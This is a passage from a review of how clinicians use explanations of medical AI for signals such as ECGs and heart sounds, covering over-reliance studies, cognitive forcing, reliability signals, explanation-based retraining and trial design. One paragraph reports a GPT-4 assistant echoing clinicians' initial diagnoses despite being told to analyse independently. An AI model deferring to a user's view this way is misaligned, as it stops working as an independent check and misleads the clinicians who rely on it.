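For signals, the closest evidence comes from researchers judging their own heat maps. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) applied integrated gradients to models that estimate heart rate from an optical pulse sensor, detect seizures and forecast a series. The researchers found the maps difficult to interpret and of limited use in all three examples. Every moment of the pulse signal mixes the heartbeat with interference, so highlighting a moment doesn't show which of the two the model used. The forecasting map mostly highlighted the latest readings. The researchers had a reason to find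 fault with ordinary heat maps, because they were proposing an alternative that assigns scores to frequencies and other components of the signal. Still, users would probably also struggle to read maps that the researchers who made them found difficult.

There is a little evidence from users about counterfactual explanations. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart-care professionals a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. Participants saw one patient's prediction explained with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual scenarios and a simple rule based on two blood values.

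Six of the 15 at first mistook the three scenarios for measurements taken at successive times, although the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. The mistake could be even more common with signals. A physician who sees two ECGs from the same patient normally assumes that one was recorded later. If the lower one were a counterfactual with a flatter ST segment, the physician could think the patient had recovered.

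Some participants also saw a risk of harmful treatment. In the scenarios, a higher level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, lowered the predicted risk. One cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give an inappropriate transfusion.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten said that it matched their clinical assessment, and nine thought they could learn something from it about how accurate or reliable the prediction was. But the chart contained no measure of accuracy, and it didn't show that Haas and colleagues had built the model from only 173 observations and considered it unfit for clinical use.

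### What to ask users about

Interviews are an inexpensive way to find out what people need from a display before anyone builds it. The German heart specialists and the Australian intensive-care staff wanted to see trends, because a steep rise can matter more than the latest value. A standard SHAP list gives each reading a score but doesn't show how the reading has changed. The heart specialists also asked for normal ranges, and six of the Australians wanted to know how certain the prediction was.

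Unfamiliar terms are also a problem. Haas and colleagues interviewed a cardiologist with 25 years' experience who didn't know what a SHAP value was. A clear label might have prevented the confusion over the three scenarios. Some obstacles are unrelated to the explanation. One of the Dutch AI experts said that some doctors won't use a tool if they have to look something up in another system.

Interviews can't establish whether an explanation works, because people can't observe what they would have decided without it. People can even prefer a less helpful explanation. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants liked written explanations best, but when the model was wrong, they were less accurate with text alone than with heat maps. In the dosing experiment, doctors' ratings of usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

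The interviewers may also have influenced the answers. The British ECG team and the OxSys researchers asked about technology that their own projects were developing, and one of the German interviewers had helped develop the prototype. Participants may have been too polite to criticise the technology.

Even so, these studies went further than most research on explained models. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11 percent relied on feedback from health professionals. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) counted 64 studies that reported an explanation method, few of which connected the explanations to what clinicians did.

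## Ways of keeping the human checking, and how well they work

Giving people an explanation to check doesn't ensure that they check it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but didn't help them overrule wrong advice. Designers have therefore tried to change how people use the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most of these attempts into designs that push users to weigh the evidence themselves and designs that show them how reliable the system is. Another approach uses the explanation to repair the model, so that users have fewer errors to catch.

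### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing came from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people follow or ignore a system's advice based on a general impression of how good the system is, and rarely examine each explanation. An interface that interrupts this habit might make them look at the case in front of them.

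In the experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75 percent of the time, and explained its suggestions with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar the flavours were.

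Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for these three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
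| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people without any AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three meals in four, the averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forcing seems to have made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, though the average gain on a wrong suggestion was larger than the average loss on a right one.

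All three forcing designs included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people needed one. A pause for thought might have worked as well without an explanation.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. That was true for the task as a whole, but both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 points for people who enjoy demanding thinking and 17 for the others.

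Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In another experiment it cites, showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

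### Forty heart sounds and a failing model

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested forcing with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heart recordings, which were also shown on screen as a waveform and a chart of frequencies, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

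The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations to be right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

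Accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Harder recordings don't explain the drop, since the unaided accuracy of the group that classified first showed no significant decline. From the second block on, people did worse with the AI than that group had done unaided. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and only 18 reported it when asked whether the system had changed.

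Classifying first did not help overall. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the share of wrong advice that people rejected. The group that saw the advice first rejected 65 percent of it, and the group that classified first rejected 52 percent. This difference could be chance, because the published averages and standard deviations give it a 95 percent interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with the picture of a different recording, as an additional sign of malfunction, which could have affected the two groups differently.

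Participants had a good reason to give up their own answers. Suppose a physician is right 75 percent of the time and believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

The physician should therefore side with the AI in eight disagreements out of nine. Answering independently first offers little protection if the physician has been told, and still believes, that the AI is nearly always right. Similarly, in the study by Schlicker and colleagues, people who classified first became less confident in their unaided answers although those answers were no less accurate, so they may have doubted themselves more than the AI.

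The decline in this trial was much faster than most real ones would be, which should have made it easier to notice. But participants couldn't examine the patient or look at other test results, which they could do at work.

### Who should answer first?

The ECG readers in Siena also did better when they saw the advice first, but in the skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, results were better when the human answered first. Two further studies show why the evidence conflicts.

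Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it. These eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, although they had disagreed with the AI about 1,400 times. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, because those findings have the most dependable reference answers.

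| | Advice first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's advice first seems to have made radiologists follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that showing the advice first works better when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, because it gains two points when the advice is right and loses four when it is wrong. But the differences are small for a study of this size. Across all findings, accuracy was 91 percent with advice first, 90 percent with the human first, and 94 percent for the AI alone.

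In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them, consulting it either before or after making their own assessment. Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 percent. Those who consulted it second scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent afterward. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

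The findings may conflict because people can anchor on either their own answer or the model's. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, attribute over-reliance to automation bias and under-use of AI to "self-anchoring", in which clinicians stick to their own first judgement. The visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues seems to be an example of self-anchoring. Participants answered before seeing the model's answers, and were still right only about half the time after seeing them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reports the same figures, adds that participants had been told the model was right about 76 percent of the time. Which kind of anchoring does more harm depends on whether the person or the model is right more often.

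Another explanation applies to language models, which can anchor on the clinician's opinion. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3 percent when it hadn't, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. An AI that repeats the clinician's opinion is of little use as a check on it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports in its title that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. An ordinary ECG classifier doesn't have this problem, because its input is the trace and not the physician's opinion.

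Neither explanation accounts for the last block of the heart-sound trial, where the group that saw the advice first did better even though all the advice was wrong. Chance might explain it, because these studies compare small groups of different people. In most of them, nobody measured how well the advice-first group did unaided, so one group may have been more skilled. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians became more accurate whether the AI contributed during their reasoning or after it, although some gave up correct diagnoses.

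A hospital could avoid the question of order by never showing physicians the model's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent human and AI judgements. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time and a model 90 percent, with independent errors on a yes-or-no question. They will agree on 74 percent of cases and be right on 97 percent of those. A colleague can review the rest. In practice, people and models often make errors on the same cases, so the share of agreed answers that are right would be lower than 97 percent.

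### Showing when the model is reliable

To decide which outputs to doubt, users need information that varies from case to case, such as the model's confidence in each output or its record on similar cases.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues compared these signals in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), an experiment with 272 online participants. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, based on a table of facts such as age, education and working hours. The model was right on 32 of the 40. To estimate its record on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the share of each group that the model had judged correctly, for example "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

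| Shown to participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its record on similar cases, with its overall accuracy | 81.5% |
| Prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80 percent that someone would get by accepting every prediction. But the record on similar cases led to scores only 1.9 points higher than a statement of overall accuracy did, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the record works better.

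The signals helped only when they were right. The researchers had chosen the model's eight errors so that the signal was low for four and misleadingly high for four. People who saw either signal followed fewer of the low-signal errors, but more of the high-signal ones, than people who saw only the prediction.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians. It describes the record on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original experiment gives little support for this. People who saw the record followed slightly fewer of the model's confident errors than people who saw its confidence, but the difference was not significant, and both groups followed more of them than people who saw no signal. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes.

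Other experiments also found modest benefits. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were slightly more accurate when they saw the model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction (p = 0.049), and their confidence matched their accuracy better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of the kinds of cases a model tended to get wrong. In one of its tasks, most of the gain came from cases outside those descriptions, because people relied on the model more there. Such descriptions can therefore reduce under-reliance even if they don't help people catch errors.

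For an ECG, a useful signal might be the model's accuracy on earlier recordings with the same amount of electrical noise or from patients with pacemakers. A physician could combine this with their own reading more easily than a heat map, because it shows directly how much to rely on the output. But someone has to keep the accuracy figures up to date. The 96 percent figure in the heart-sound trial was also a reliability signal, and it no longer described the system participants were using.

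### Learning from outcomes

People could notice a decline in a model's accuracy if they learned which outputs had been wrong. The procedure in the heart-sound trial included no such feedback. With feedback, a participant would typically have seen one error in the first ten recordings and four in the next ten. A model that was still 90 percent accurate would make four or more errors in ten recordings only about 1 percent of the time.

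However, people don't always act on what they see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute report experiments from 2026 in which 223 physicians followed an AI's wrong classifications even though patients' recoveries contradicted them. To learn from a recovery, a physician has to connect it with an earlier classification and conclude that the AI was wrong, not that the patient was unusual. A screen that lists each classification beside the patient's outcome would make the connection easier to see.

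Behzad and colleagues told all participants after every decision whether it was right. The study's results may therefore depend on this feedback, which hospital staff rarely get.

Small declines are also too gradual for one person to detect. Someone would need to know the outcomes of about 320 cases to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a model's error rate has risen from 10 to 15 percent. A hospital that pools its cases might collect that many in a few days, while a single physician could need months. Schlicker and colleagues also conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

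### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI presents competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer for people to accept. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further. For an ECG, an evaluative system might list a raised ST segment in neighbouring leads as evidence for a heart attack, and the same change in almost every lead as evidence for inflammation around the heart. The physician then has to choose between the two diagnoses.

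In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea by giving 290 people word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI. Others got an AI recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternatives. The rest got no recommendation but could explore evidence and uncertainty.

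Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to look at the kinds of errors people made. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person detects and *F* the share of absent themes that they wrongly accept, then

*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the person tells present themes from absent ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they want before they say yes, and it is 0 for someone with no leaning either way.

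People without AI had an estimated criterion of 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because it doesn't show up in measures of accuracy.

At a criterion of 1.16, people were rejecting too many real themes, so lowering it towards neutral isn't necessarily harmful. For someone with a *d*′ of 1, lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes detected from 25 to 37 percent and the share of absent themes accepted from 5 to 9 percent. That could be worthwhile when screening for heart attacks but not when accusing someone of fraud. Still, the shift shows that an explanation can make people accept a conclusion on less evidence, although explanations are meant to do the opposite.

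People also took longer when given evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 when given a recommendation. The extra time might be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but hardly for an alarm.

Counterfactual explanations could prompt a similar comparison. If the screen shows that the output would change to "normal" with an ST segment half a millimetre lower, a physician can measure the segment again and decide whether the difference is real. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this helps people catch errors in signals. It could also confuse physicians, as it did the German heart specialists who mistook three scenarios for successive measurements.

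### Correcting the model through its explanation

In the approaches described so far, the user has to catch each error as it comes. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something irrelevant, the user could also report it once and have the developers retrain the model. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) developed a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the parts of the input that the model should ignore, and training penalises any attribution to those parts.

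Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, adapted the method to time series. For each moment *t* in a series, let *e*ₜ be its attribution and let *a*ₜ be 1 if a person has marked it as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

error on the labels + λ × average over all series of Σₜ (*a*ₜ*e*ₜ)²

An attribution of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum if it falls on a marked moment and nothing if it falls elsewhere. The number λ sets how much accuracy on the training labels the model should give up to avoid relying on the marked stretches. Ross and colleagues used the slope of the model's output as the attribution, while Kraus and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients.

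Some irrelevant signals, such as mains hum in an ECG, can run through a whole recording. Kraus and colleagues therefore also use a Fourier transform to convert the attribution into frequencies, so that a person can mark one frequency as irrelevant and leave every moment available to the model.

Most of the tests of the method used an artificial shortcut, a pattern that gave away the answer, which was added to the training data but left out of the test data. The factory data already had a natural shortcut. The task was to detect defective runs of a metal press, but the press's speed also changed the signal, so an expert marked the stretches that varied with speed. The table shows results on the test data for shortcuts that can be located in time.

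| Task | Trained with the shortcut | After correction | Trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fault detection (accuracy) | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| Sleep recordings (accuracy) | 10% | 54% | 62% |
| Factory press (accuracy) | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| Energy forecast (squared error, lower is better) | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The corrections recovered much of the lost performance. They worked even when only 5 percent of the series had marks, and performance fell only slightly when up to 10 percent of the marks were wrong. This makes the method practical for experts with little time.

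However, software marked the artificial shortcuts, using the researchers' knowledge of where the shortcuts were. A user would first have to recognise a shortcut from the attribution, and even data scientists missed most of the faults Kaur and colleagues had planted. Users could also mark a real sign of disease as irrelevant because they don't recognise it, and the model would learn to ignore it.

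### Corrected maps and unchanged reasons

Ross and colleagues state that the method depends on the explanation describing the model's behaviour faithfully. If it doesn't, training can remove the attribution without changing the behaviour.

Suppose an ECG model outputs "heart attack" whenever the strength of some electrical artefact exceeds 0.5, and in real recordings the strength is always either 0 or 1. The output jumps at 0.5 but is flat at 0 and 1, so its slope is zero for every real recording. A penalty on the slope is then also zero, and a map of slopes does not mark the artefact, even though removing it would change the diagnosis.

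Integrated gradients would detect this, because it follows the output from 0 to 1. But it wouldn't prevent the model from switching to a copy of the same information. If the artefact appears in two leads and the user marks it in one, the model can use the other. Kraus and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added one shortcut in time and another in frequency to the sleep data. Accuracy was 10 percent without correction, 24 percent after correcting only the time shortcut, 4 percent after correcting only the frequency shortcut, and 48 percent after correcting both. On the press data, new maps made after a first correction also showed that the model was still using other irrelevant stretches.

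A map that looks right while the model still relies on the artefact is worse for users than the original map, because a careful physician could at least notice the problem in the original. Developers should therefore test a corrected model on data without the artefact, as Kraus and colleagues did, before relying on its new maps.

### Labels that repeat the model's advice

Retraining also needs labels, and these often come from people who have seen the model's output. The company in Fogliato and colleagues' study already used its AI to help radiologists label new training data. On the findings with the most dependable reference answers, radiologists who saw the advice first ended up agreeing with 38 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 34 percent for those who answered before seeing it. If the company had used these answers as labels, more than a third of those errors would have gone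 back into training as correct answers. Radiologists make mistakes without advice too, so some of the same errors would have entered the training data anyway.

The next model would learn to repeat the errors, and a test against labels from the same process would count them as correct. Its measured accuracy could rise while its real accuracy stayed the same or fell. Corrections to explanations can have the same problem, because a user who has seen hundreds of the model's heat maps may come to think the places it usually marks are the right ones. To detect this, developers need some cases where people have assigned the labels and marked the relevant parts of the series without seeing the model's output or heat maps.

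## How to test an explanation with the people who will use it

Researchers rarely run the kind of test that would show whether an explanation improves decisions. According to Kraft and colleagues, only about 20 percent of evaluations of explainable AI include a user study, and only about 5 percent involve real users doing their real task. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted all papers on the subject, including those without an evaluation, and found human studies in 128 of 18,254, or 0.7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a study only if the paper's wording suggested that people had taken part.

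*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 health care papers that had passed a first screening for user studies, and only 82 met all the criteria. Among the others, 84 had no user study, 39 didn't evaluate the explanation, 19 used a simulated model, and 18 recruited people without relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging predictions of breast cancer.

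Studies that do involve users often measure opinions rather than behaviour. In the review by Strong and colleagues, most of the 57 studies that measured trust relied on self-reports. Only 17 looked at behaviour such as overriding the model, and six checked whether trust matched the model's accuracy. *What-If Explanations Over Time* finds that research on counterfactual explanations for time series has concentrated on algorithms, and that researchers still need user studies to learn whether clinicians find them useful.

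### Three levels of evaluation

Kraft and colleagues follow a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, which sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who does what | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Software tests the explanation, without any people | Whether the explanation reflects the model |
| Human-grounded | People, often not the intended users, do a simplified task | Whether people understand the explanation, and how it influences them |
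| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task | Whether the explanation improves the decisions it is meant to support |

*INSIGHTS* (2026) is a human-grounded study of software that selects example stretches of a time series to show people how a prediction model behaves. The researchers recruited science and engineering students, taught them to read the graphs, checked that they could, and showed them examples from share-price data. A study like this can show whether students learn how a model behaves, but not whether a trader who saw the same examples would make better trades.

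Tests that don't involve professionals are still useful for deciding which explanations to test with them. If a heat map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, there is little reason to ask cardiologists to evaluate it. But an explanation that passes these tests still needs to be tested with professionals.

### Four groups of readers

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that monitors patients' ECGs for a dangerous heart rhythm. When the model raises an alarm, a heat map marks the stretch of signal that contributed most. The users are nurses and physicians, and a panel of cardiologists can later use the whole recording to settle which alarms were right. A trial would randomly assign the readers to four groups, or arms:

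- the recording alone
- the recording and the model's output
- the recording, the output and the real heat map
- the recording, the output and an uninformative heat map

The unaided arm shows which cases people get right without the model. Comparing the second and third arms measures the effect of adding the explanation. The fourth arm shows whether that effect comes from the information in the heat map or from having any heat map on the screen.

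Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used such an arm in an experiment where 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Everyone who received advice saw predictions from the same model. Some also saw its real heat maps, some saw maps from a model trained to rely on the background, and some saw random patches that missed the face.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) |
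|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and map from the faulty model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's prediction improved people's guesses, but adding any of the maps made no significant difference to how good the guesses were or how close they were to the model's. One participant noticed that the random maps were poor at finding faces but said "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". The real maps were rated 5.37 out of 7, which would have looked like a success if the study hadn't included random maps for comparison.

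Readers might dismiss random patches on an ECG too easily. A better choice would be a heat map from another patient for whom the model gave the same output, stretched to fit the new patient's heartbeats. It would colour a similar amount of the signal in plausible places, but would contain no information about the new patient's recording. Because this misleads readers, the trial should use only old recordings, and the researchers should tell readers about the false maps afterwards.

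The results could then separate several explanations for a change in the share of the model's errors that readers catch.

| Errors caught, compared with the output alone | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| More with the real map only | The information in the map helps |
| More with both maps | Any map makes people look more carefully |
| Fewer with both maps | Any map makes the output more convincing |
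| Fewer with the real map only | The content of the map is persuasive even when the output is wrong |

To calculate RAIR and RSR, the researchers need each reader's answer before the advice appears. Readers in the unaided arm should also get a second look at each recording and be able to revise their answer, so that all four arms have the same opportunity to reconsider. However, recording a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing. If the hospital plans to show the model's output immediately, the trial should too, even though the researchers then can't calculate RAIR or RSR. They can still compare how often each arm gives the wrong answer on the recordings the model got wrong.

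### Choosing and replaying the recordings

Every arm should use the same recordings. Otherwise an explanation can seem to help only because its recordings were easier, as may have happened in the sleep study. But if everyone judges the same ten model errors, the results may apply only to those ten. It is better to draw many different sets of recordings from a large collection and use each set once in every arm. The analysis should then account for differences in readers' skill and recordings' difficulty, as Chu and colleagues did for participants and photographs.

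The seeded errors should be mistakes the model really made, shown with the heat maps the software computed for them. If researchers instead change a correct output to a wrong one, they have to invent an explanation for it or keep the old one, as in the simulated sepsis trial. Neither explanation is what users would see when the model fails.

The error rate should also be realistic. Chu and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was more accurate than earlier human guesses on only half of them. However, people who often see a model fail may become more suspicious of it than they would be at work. If the ECG model is wrong on one recording in ten, it should be wrong on about one in ten of the recordings shown to readers in the trial.

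Some of those errors should be missed events. Karraz and Shahin give the example of a system that finds 95 percent of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If a department requires radiologists to record their own assessment before they see a flagged finding, nothing prompts that extra check when the system misses a nodule. A trial that seeds only false alarms would not reveal this danger, because readers who do well on false alarms might still do badly on misses.

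Finally, the test should present the signal as it would arrive on the ward. Readers should see only what was available at each moment, and the heat map should appear with the alarm rather than after the event. Researchers can then record when someone responds as well as what they decide. Readers also shouldn't learn which alarms were right any sooner than they would at work, because immediate feedback could teach them to spot errors they would never learn about in practice.

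### How many readers?

The trial needs enough wrong outputs, not just enough recordings. Suppose readers catch 60 percent of the model's errors when they see the output alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45 percent when the heat map is added. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of wrong-advice decisions in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

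The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the significance level and the power. The term in square brackets measures how much single decisions vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect.

This formula assumes that all 170 decisions are independent. But someone who accepts one false alarm is more likely to accept the next, so ten decisions from one reader contain less information than one decision from each of ten readers. If each reader sees *m* wrong outputs and any two decisions by the same reader have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

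1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten wrong outputs per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the trial needs about 323 wrong-advice decisions, or 33 readers, in each arm. The table shows how the required sample size changes with the number of wrong outputs each reader sees, assuming the model is wrong on one recording in ten.

| Wrong outputs per reader | Recordings per reader | Wrong-advice decisions per arm | Readers per arm |
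|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 100 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 200 | 493 | 25 |

Recruiting more readers and giving each one fewer recordings reduces the total number of readings needed, from 5,000 per arm in the bottom row to 2,400 in the top row. But clinicians are hard to recruit, so the middle row may be a reasonable compromise. At two minutes per recording, each reader would need three hours and 20 minutes, preferably spread over several sessions. Four arms would need 132 readers, compared with 86 doctors in the dosing experiment, so several hospitals would probably have to take part.

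Even this trial could miss a smaller effect. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people were about six percentage points less accurate on wrong findings with text explanations than with heat maps. To detect a fall of that size, from 60 to 54 percent, the ECG trial would need about 203 readers in each arm. To measure the effect separately for false alarms and missed events, it would also need ten of each per reader, which would double the number of recordings.

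Chu and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 546 guesses per arm to detect a difference of one year, and collected about 828, ten from each participant. They estimated the power at 93 percent, but seem to have treated the guesses as independent. If one person's guesses had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the power would be closer to 70 percent, although adjusting for the difficulty of each photograph would raise it somewhat.

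### What to measure

The main result should be the share of wrong outputs that readers catch, and the researchers should specify it before the trial starts. They should also report, as a separate figure, the share of right outputs that readers accept. If there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, an average across all outputs would mostly reflect how readers handled the right ones.

Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. Suppose the heat map helps readers catch 20 more false alarms but makes them overlook five more dangerous rhythms. The number of errors falls by 15, but if a missed rhythm does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm rises by the equivalent of 30 false alarms. The researchers should agree on such weights with clinicians before they see any results, so that they cannot choose weights that favour their product.

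Time matters for the same reason. A heat map that helps readers catch an extra false alarm but delays every response by 20 seconds could be harmful in an emergency. Strong and colleagues also describe work that ordinary timings leave out, such as resolving differences between a user's judgment and the model's output, documenting decisions and explaining the system's behaviour to colleagues or patients. The uninformative map also shows how much of any delay comes simply from having something more to look at.

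Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings with observed behaviour and measures of whether people rely on the model when it is correct, at different error rates and under time pressure. Ratings are worth collecting because staff may refuse to use a display they dislike. But they can't be the main result, because participants in the age experiment gave real and random maps nearly equal ratings.

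### Ten clinicians, ten responses

When the answer is a number, researchers also have to decide what counts as right advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did this by comparing the model with the person it was advising. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed from ultrasound images of the baby's head. Each judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images of known gestational age.

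Let *y* be the true age, *p* the person's unaided estimate, *q* their final estimate and *m* the model's estimate. The person relied on the model if they moved closer to it:

|*q* − *m*| < |*p* − *m*|

Relying on it was justified if the model was closer to the truth than the person had been:

|*m* − *y*| < |*p* − *y*|

Reliance is appropriate if both statements are true or both are false. It is over-reliance if only the first is true, and under-reliance if only the second is. With these definitions, the researchers don't have to choose an arbitrary cut-off, such as counting every estimate within a week as right.

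| | Unaided | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate clearly helped, but the model alone did better, with an average error of 9.4 days. After the explanation was added, the only significant change was a small rise in confidence. Based on the published results for each person, the 95% interval for the change in average error runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

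The average also hides large differences between people. With the explanation, six people became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. The second person wrote that the explanations had "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Nobody repeated a stage under the same conditions, so some of these changes may be due to practice or normal day-to-day variation, but the largest seem too big for that.

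People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74), unlike in the dosing experiment. With ten people, the correlation could easily be a coincidence. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

Such differences between people also affect how many participants a trial needs. With the model's estimate alone, agreement averaged 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 points between clinicians. That spread implies a correlation of about 0.4 between decisions by the same person. If readers in the ECG trial varied as much in how they handled wrong outputs, each arm would need about 79 readers instead of 33. The 0.4 figure comes from agreement across all cases, and the correlation for accepting wrong advice may differ, so the researchers should estimate it in a small pilot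 before they decide how many readers to recruit.

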